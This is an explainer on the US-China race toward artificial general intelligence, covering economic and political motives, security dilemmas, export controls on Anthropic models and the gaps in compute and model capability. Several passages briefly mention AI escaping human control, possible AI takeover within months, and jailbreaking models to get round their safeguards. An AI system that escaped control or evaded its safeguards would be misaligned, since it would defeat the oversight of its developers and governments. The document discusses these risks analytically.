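# The great-power race to AGI: economic gain, political stability and the Cold War comparison

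## What is the AGI race, and who is in it?

The AGI race is the competition among companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, at least as well as people can. The competitors hope for profit, economic growth, military strength or political control. Critics worry that haste will lead developers to neglect safety, and that rivalry over AGI could bring the two countries, both nuclear powers, closer to war. Other observers doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal.

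American officials often speak of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to race for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both as signs that the idea of an AI race has taken hold in the United States, and argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach the same goal.

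### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans across most cognitive tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as able to stand in for human thought on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. A few writers maintain that AGI has already arrived, a claim that is easier to defend if the test is breadth of competence than if it is whether an employer could do without people. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) preferred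 to ask about particular abilities: whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work alone for long periods, or change the outcome of a military contest.

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far more capable than any human. In official American documents, the term can also mean ordinary AI, because the US administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI in September 2026.

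Compute is the usual shorthand for the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. It matters to the race because it is physical and, unlike a model's code, cannot be stolen by copying. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

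The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work as agents, carrying out long tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. They already do a good deal of the engineering that goes into their successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that the American developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

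Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep the AI and lay off all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without the AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Rendall and colleagues cite a much later forecast from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

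These dates are twenty years apart, partly because they refer to different milestones. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower feat than outperforming people at nearly everything, and the survey's respondents answered before most of the recent progress. Later forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and accurate predictions about next year's models are weak evidence about when AI will surpass people at the last tasks they do better. Still, these results count against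 dismissing the early dates as salesmanship.

### Three contests under one name

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together three contests, which have different competitors and different prizes.

Companies compete with one another for customers and capital. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, puts the number of serious contenders at around five, while allowing that it might be as low as two or as high as a dozen. The main American frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable models, are these:

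- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT;
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and which makes the Claude models;
- Google, which makes Gemini;
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram;
- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose AI business began as the separate firm xAI.

Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group; and Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. They also recall that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

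States compete for power: a say over technical standards, leverage over other countries, and an economy that can outgrow a rival's. The two that matter most are the United States and China. Companies build the leading models, and both governments influence them through money, regulation and trade policy. Successive American administrations have used export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology to foreign buyers. Beijing's goals are less clear than the American story suggests. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but has not become the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry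 and partly because of Beijing's policy.

Militaries also compete for better weapons and better intelligence about their enemies. Much of this contest involves not AGI but "narrow" AI, which is built for a specific task such as detecting submarines in background noise. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI and have only begun to consider how more general AI would affect the balance of power.

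The three contests reinforce one another. Companies sell to armed forces, and executives invoke foreign rivals when they argue about policy at home. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But success in one contest need not carry over to another. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, investors will care a great deal, but the balance between the United States and China will not change. Analysts sometimes merge the contests on purpose. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume in their mathematical model that countries guide the choices of their firms. This keeps the model simple but leaves out the rivalry between firms, which most of their engineers feel every day.

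### Why arriving first might matter

First-mover advantage is how much more a competitor gains by reaching AGI first rather than second. Abraham and colleagues call the first country's payoff *A* and the second country's payoff *B*. Both are above zero, because the second country can still adopt the technology. The more *A* exceeds *B*, the stronger the reason to hurry.

Some of the difference would come from familiar sources, such as setting standards, entering markets early and deploying new weapons. The more distinctive argument is that once AI systems can do AI research, they will build better systems, which will do better research in turn. Writers on the subject call a rapid version of this cycle an intelligence explosion. More than half the participants in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years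 of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

That would alarm whoever came second, because it would widen the leader's advantage. Suppose two developers are six months apart, and the leader's research speeds up tenfold when it reaches some threshold. By the time the follower reaches the same threshold, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but the gap in capability is now ten times as large.

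Whether a lead grows or shrinks is the subject of Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, which models a leading and a following economy. One quantity in the model, λ, is the rate at which the gap in the quality of their technology changes of its own accord. Leaving aside every other influence, and measuring the gap on a logarithmic scale, it follows

gap(*t*) = gap(0) × *e*^(λ*t*), with *t* in years.

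If λ is −0.30, copying and catch-up halve the gap in about 2.3 years, while a λ of +0.5 doubles it in about 1.4 years. In the full model, a lead also compounds because wide use of AI yields experience that improves it, and because income from AI pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In about a fifth, the two economies drifted back towards parity. Of the hundredfold cases, 96 percent had a positive λ, which indicates self-improving AI.

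These shares are not probabilities. Values of λ were drawn uniformly from −0.30 to +0.5, so about five in eight runs had a self-reinforcing lead built in from the start. The upper limit assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation by rivals. If none of it survived, this source of a growing lead would disappear. The model does show that an intelligence explosion is not strictly necessary, since in a small number of runs reinvestment in hardware led to the same result more slowly. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners keep control of it.

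The argument depends on whether rivals can copy AGI. They have imitated most earlier general-purpose technologies, which supports the doubters, and spies could shorten a lead in AGI further. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a follower has some chance of succeeding. But a country that steals a model still needs the compute to run it at scale, and the stolen copy would fall out of date if the original improved every week.

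A second doubt is whether a state could make good use of AGI. CNAS argues that building it would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a tolerable cost. The speed of that process would depend partly on procurement and manufacturing. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that the first country to build AGI would probably gain some military edge, but considers the edge uncertain and easy to exaggerate. The advantage of being first depends on how fast AGI could improve itself compared with how fast rivals could copy it, and nobody yet knows how fast self-improvement would be once people were no longer the bottleneck. Governments may still act on the fear that a rival will gain a large advantage.

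### Arms races, security dilemmas and two kinds of stability

An arms race is a military build-up in which rivals respond to one another's gains. The example writers on AI usually cite is the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Ambition can start an arms race, and so can fear, through what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds.

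Car buying is an everyday example. A driver buys a heavier car to be safer in a collision, which makes collisions more dangerous for people in small cars. Some of them then buy heavier cars too, and the first driver soon loses much of the added protection, although nobody wished anyone harm.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the classic account, uses the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but German leaders knew that the same fleet could raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, whatever Britain intended. The security dilemma is worst when a rival cannot tell defensive strength from offensive strength. This is a bad sign for AI, because software that finds weak points in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them will also find weak points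 in other people's networks.

People debating AGI also use "stability" in two senses. Political stability is the security of a state's government and social order. Strategic stability means that neither of two rival powers has reason to strike first or rush to arm. A state can have one without the other. For example, if AI put millions of people out of work, it might destabilize a government whose nuclear forces remained safe.

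A paper from OpenAI on AI and international security describes the reverse case. If by 2030 AI made underwater detection technology advance ten times faster, the field would make a century's progress at the old rate by 2040. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Nuclear powers rely on submarines because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them in a first strike. Jervis explains that this safety calms both sides because a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait when the signs are ambiguous. If submarines became easy to find, two governments with contented citizens might still have reason to attack early.

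Trouble at home can affect relations abroad, as it did after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was politically stable and protected by the sea, so it could watch revolutions on the Continent with some detachment. Austria feared that they would spread to its own people, so Metternich, its leading statesman, claimed a right to intervene in the internal affairs of its neighbours. A government that expects a rival's chatbots to spread subversive ideas among its citizens is in a position closer to Austria's than to Britain's, even if no foreign weapon threatens it.

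## Do companies, Washington and Beijing want economic gain or political stability?

The main competitors all hope to gain economically from AI and all depend on a stable political order, but they differ in what they give up when the two aims conflict. Companies have mostly kept building and selling. Washington usually favours growth, but in June 2026 it forced a leading American developer to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks on security grounds. Beijing also wants growth but has a longer record of accepting commercial losses to keep the Communist Party in control.

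### Companies: missions that need money

Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither mission is about profit, but both companies think they must build frontier models to fulfil their missions, and only very large investors or revenues can pay for the compute.

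Investors have supplied the money because they expect enormous growth. When Anthropic raised funds in February 2026, it reported revenue running at $14 billion a year, and investors valued it at $380 billion, about 27 times that revenue. By May it was valued at $965 billion, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove describes a tight race with OpenAI to list first. At such valuations, keeping a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter to step aside for a rival would destroy much of what the shareholders own.

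Mission statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, because they are easy to write. Decisions that put revenue at risk are better evidence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that threatens its government business. Bove reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later resisted the administration's request to voluntarily take a new model off the market. Anthropic put principle ahead of a customer when it refused the Pentagon. Keeping the model on sale is harder to interpret, because it also protected revenue.

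Amodei also gives a political reason for staying at the frontier: a Chinese lead in AI would, he argues, gravely endanger the United States and the world. In the same essay he warns that AI could escape human control and eliminate jobs. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument more asserted than shown. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

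Customers do not pay for everything governments want. A bank will pay for software that handles its accounts reliably, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) starts from this kind of mismatch. Private firms lead AI development, so their commercial incentives will affect how well the United States can limit misuse, keep AI systems controllable and preserve its advantage over rivals.

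### Washington: growth first, with exceptions

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration proposed to remove regulations, build data centres and power plants faster, and sell American AI abroad. It expected AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time.

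The same month, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It aims to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and "governance models", to strengthen alliances and secure American dominance. On this view, economic gain and security do not conflict, because each sale abroad earns money and ties another country to American suppliers.

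The American economy has also come to depend on AI investment. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. That category includes much besides AI, and Furman cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged some growth elsewhere. Even so, a collapse in AI spending would probably hurt employment and savings, so an administration that wants political stability at home has its own reason to keep the boom going.

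Washington has sometimes put commerce ahead of security. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, attributes the decision to a belief that "good enough" chips would earn money and spread American standards without endangering the American lead. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) repeats a warning from CNAS analysts that such sales threaten a key American advantage.

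The priorities reversed in June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally capable in cybersecurity, which made it useful to both hackers and defenders. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an order on such models in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

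In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would let developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were covered. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

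Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic, applying export controls to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public, had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

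Officials said they feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards against malicious use. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). While the ban was in force, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

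Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps made the scheme voluntary in name only. A developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to a president who has used federal power against his opponents. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

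The June ban shows that Washington will give up sales when officials see an immediate threat. It is weaker evidence of Washington's lasting priorities, because the ban lasted only eighteen days and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published by the political-risk firm Stratfor, warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The danger officials described was hacking by hostile outsiders, which is a matter of national security more than of political stability at home.

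### Beijing: growth within limits

China's main AI programme focuses more on using AI than inventing it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70 percent adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Adoption is a loose measure of economic change, since people will meet part of the target just by replacing old phones with ones that have AI built in.

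Beijing's larger purpose is to move the economy away from low-cost exports, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025) explain in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. That does not require the best models. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that China could make its leading industries substantially more productive even if its models and chips lag behind, and that early gains could help it improve both. Growth also supports political stability, because the Communist Party faces no competitive elections and rising living standards are one of its main claims to rule.

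The limits the party places on AI are clearest in its rules on content. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that encourages people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, or that undermines national unity or social stability. A developer whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) interprets "core socialist values" as a demand that AI adhere to the party's view of history and morality.

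Regulators made some concessions to industry before the rules took effect. Their first draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final version requires developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts systems they do not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore do research under few of these restrictions, but must comply with them before it can sell a chatbot in China.

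Beijing showed in 2020 and 2021 how much money it will forgo. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before what would have been the largest stock-market debut in history. They fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in April 2021. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing service that had just listed in New York, and barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Shareholders lost hundreds of billions of dollars.

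Political control only partly explains the campaign. A regulator in a democracy might also have objected to Ant arranging huge numbers of loans for which banks carried nearly all the risk. But Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized China's financial regulators shortly before they acted, and the speed and breadth of the campaign showed other entrepreneurs that challenging the state was risky.

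Beijing has since tried to regain their confidence. Xi Jinping met Ma and other business leaders in February 2025. A law passed that April promises private firms stronger protection, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take as a sign that the state is relaxing its control. Chinese AI developers know that the party could still act as it did in 2020.

### Jobs

Economic gain and political stability conflict most directly over employment, since employers profit from AI partly by needing fewer people. Chinese planners anticipated this, and their AI Plus plan calls for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had gone further and pressed employers to slow job losses. Beijing is urging companies to adopt AI quickly while discouraging them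 from saving labour, which is one of the main reasons to adopt it.

AI can also reduce employment without layoffs if employers stop hiring. Pressing companies to keep their staff does little to prevent this. It hurts graduates looking for a first job, while people already in work notice less. For a time, a government may survive this more easily than mass layoffs. But young people who cannot start a career are a familiar source of unrest, and Beijing has particular reason to worry about them. The American action plan assumed that AI would complement workers, and it relied mainly on research and retraining in case that proved wrong. Conner, who sees growing public distrust of AI, urges Congress to address concern about job losses as well.

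### Is China racing to AGI at all?

Some American advocates of a race treat China's participation as obvious. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AGI Memo* (2025) describes the United States and China as "openly competing for global leadership in AGI". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the project. But he and Selina Xu have since argued, as CSIS notes, that AGI is distracting American technology firms while China concentrates on near-term applications.

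Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, develops that view more fully, arguing that the competition has split into several domains, including the most capable models, computing infrastructure, worldwide standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one domain does not automatically bring a lead in the others, so the United States could lead in advanced AI services while China leads in cheap models and AI-equipped machines. Kahl calls this outcome "asymmetric" bipolarity. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests, including one to integrate AI into the economy while managing the disruption.

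Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made a stronger claim in 2025, concluding that the race to AGI was real but that American companies were racing one another. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

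Chinese developers' statements are the best evidence on the other side. DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Like their American rivals, these companies have reasons to exaggerate, because grand ambitions attract talent and capital. But Alibaba has also committed more than $50 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

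Official statements are more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a messy, still-developing mixture of them all. More recently, according to Rapley, Chinese authorities have responded to American fears about runaway AI by saying that the United States is welcome to slow down but China does not intend to.

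China's present priorities may also reflect its limited resources. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites a shortage of compute and capital as one reason for the emphasis on efficiency, adoption and physical machines. A country that cannot buy enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to promote smaller ones. If the shortage eased, or if an American developer showed that AGI was close, Beijing might quickly change its priorities, and Chinese companies would already have much of the expertise needed.

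On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the Chinese state supports them but has not made AGI its central aim. The argument that China is not racing to build AGI is weaker now because it relies heavily on conditions in 2025, before the past year's advances in AI. Nobody has produced evidence of a secret national project, although outsiders might not detect one.

### How AGI could strengthen or weaken each power

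CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: through economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control, and effects on domestic politics. It warns that each could harm a country that reached AGI as well as help it.

Economic growth is the most familiar reason to pursue AGI. A country with AGI could in effect add millions of skilled workers by running more copies of a model. The United States has far more compute to run those copies, while China has more factories to make what they design. But the gains could go mostly to the owners of AI. In China, where household spending is already weak, that would leave companies with more goods and too few customers. In the United States, most federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, so the government could have to support more unemployed people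 from a smaller tax base.

The country whose models people consult for news, advice and schooling would gain influence over information. Drexel fears that cheap Chinese models will outcompete slightly better American ones and carry the Communist Party's values abroad. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, which helps them spread but weakens Beijing's control. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions the model had avoided because of Chinese censorship. Within China, the party's problem is that a model that reasons well about other subjects may also reason well about politics.

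AGI could help a military design weapons, analyze intelligence and plan operations faster. The country that gained these abilities would be stronger in a war, but it might frighten its rival into acting before the advantage grew.

Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it, differs from the other mechanisms because neither country would gain from it. The leader would probably face this danger first, but whoever came second would also be at risk, because software that escaped from an American company might not stay in America. This is the weakness in the reply that America should slow its own development.

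AGI could affect political stability most through domestic politics. AI that read every message and watched every camera could help the Communist Party suppress dissent with fewer police and informers, but it would also make the party more dependent on the system and the engineers who ran it. Democratic governments would be tempted to use control over AI for partisan ends. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to the newest models before an election. CNAS recommends that Washington build programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and so treats cohesion at home as part of the competition with China.

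How these mechanisms combined would depend on who had AGI. CNAS distinguishes four periods: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. These periods might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrived gradually or out of sight. A government might then not know whether its rival was about to gain an advantage, already had one, or had built something it could not turn into power.

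## How large is the American lead, and have attempts to hold China back worked?

The best American models are about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also has perhaps seven to nine times as much computing capacity, but it may have no lead in using AI across the economy. American export controls have kept China short of chips but have not stopped Chinese developers from matching American models within months.

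### Model capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The American lead in months depends partly on how one measures it. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. If a Chinese model scores 50 in December, and American models scored 48 in April and 53 in July, the lag is eight months measured from the April model and five measured from the July model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's results and measure the distance between the curves.

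Accounts from 2026 differ on whether the gap is growing. In April, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by December 8 every Chinese model had fallen out of the top ten in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, compared with a gap of four points in January.

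Some of that increase comes from a change in the test. The current version gives much more weight to complex agent tasks and unpublished questions, and Chinese models do worse on both. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so the earlier scores may have made Chinese models look stronger than they were. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. That change is real, but it comes from a short run of American releases, and the next Chinese releases could reverse it.

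The most recent estimate of the lead in months concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model, released in October, with Anthropic's, released in June. They did about equally well on three new ranges, and neither completed the hardest. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese in its tests, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same. Barry reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

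Estimates of the general lead are a little longer. The China analyst Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months. All these figures exclude unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer.

### Computing capacity

The May 2025 figures cited earlier amount to a five-to-one American lead in compute. Wang now puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. Nobody has a full count, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like the identity checks banks make on their customers to learn how much compute Chinese users have.

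Single sites are easier to measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

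That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the share could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent. At least two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger, and the national gap is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a directory of data centres, projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

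Chips are a bigger obstacle for China than electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. But that power is of little use for AI without chips, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

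Fast memory is China's tightest bottleneck. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, or it sits idle much of the time for lack of data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at around 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 percent.

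Export controls don't account for all of this gap, because Chinese developers also have less capital. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about twelve times what Alibaba committed to spend over three years.

Such a large gap in compute can coexist with a lag of months because the frontier moves so fast. Let *r* be the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. Let *g* be the factor by which each side's "effective compute", meaning hardware multiplied by improvements in method, grows in a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after

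lag = log *r* / log *g* years.

If *g* were 10, a sevenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of about ten months, and a ninefold one about eleven and a half. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats each country as a single developer. The observed lag is usually shorter, as one would expect if Chinese developers save effort by imitating American work, or if American companies divide their compute among many projects and customers.

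### Use across the economy

AI use has no agreed unit, so comparisons between the two countries depend on what one counts. The International Federation of Robotics reported that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while American factories installed about 34,000. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, also notes China's lead in robots. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, cites an American survey of companies as further evidence of China's strength in physical applications. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

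Americans, however, appear to be ahead in using chatbots and similar tools. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with 16 percent of working-age Chinese. Microsoft has better data on the use of its own products than on the use of Chinese ones, so it may have missed some Chinese users.

For everyday uses, price often matters more than having the newest model, and China has become less competitive on price. In tests that Huxiu reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

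### Four years of chip controls

According to The Information's *Why America’s AI Dream Is Failing to Launch*, American dominance in AI looked almost unassailable in 2022. That October, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of links to other chips. It expected to refuse these licences. The rule covered Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and also restricted the machines needed to make advanced chips.

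Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips but almost the same computing power. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough, which some Americans called a "Sputnik moment".

In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips by their total performance and their performance relative to size. Sales of the A800 and H800 stopped. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had far less computing power but very fast memory, making it poor for training large models but good for running them.

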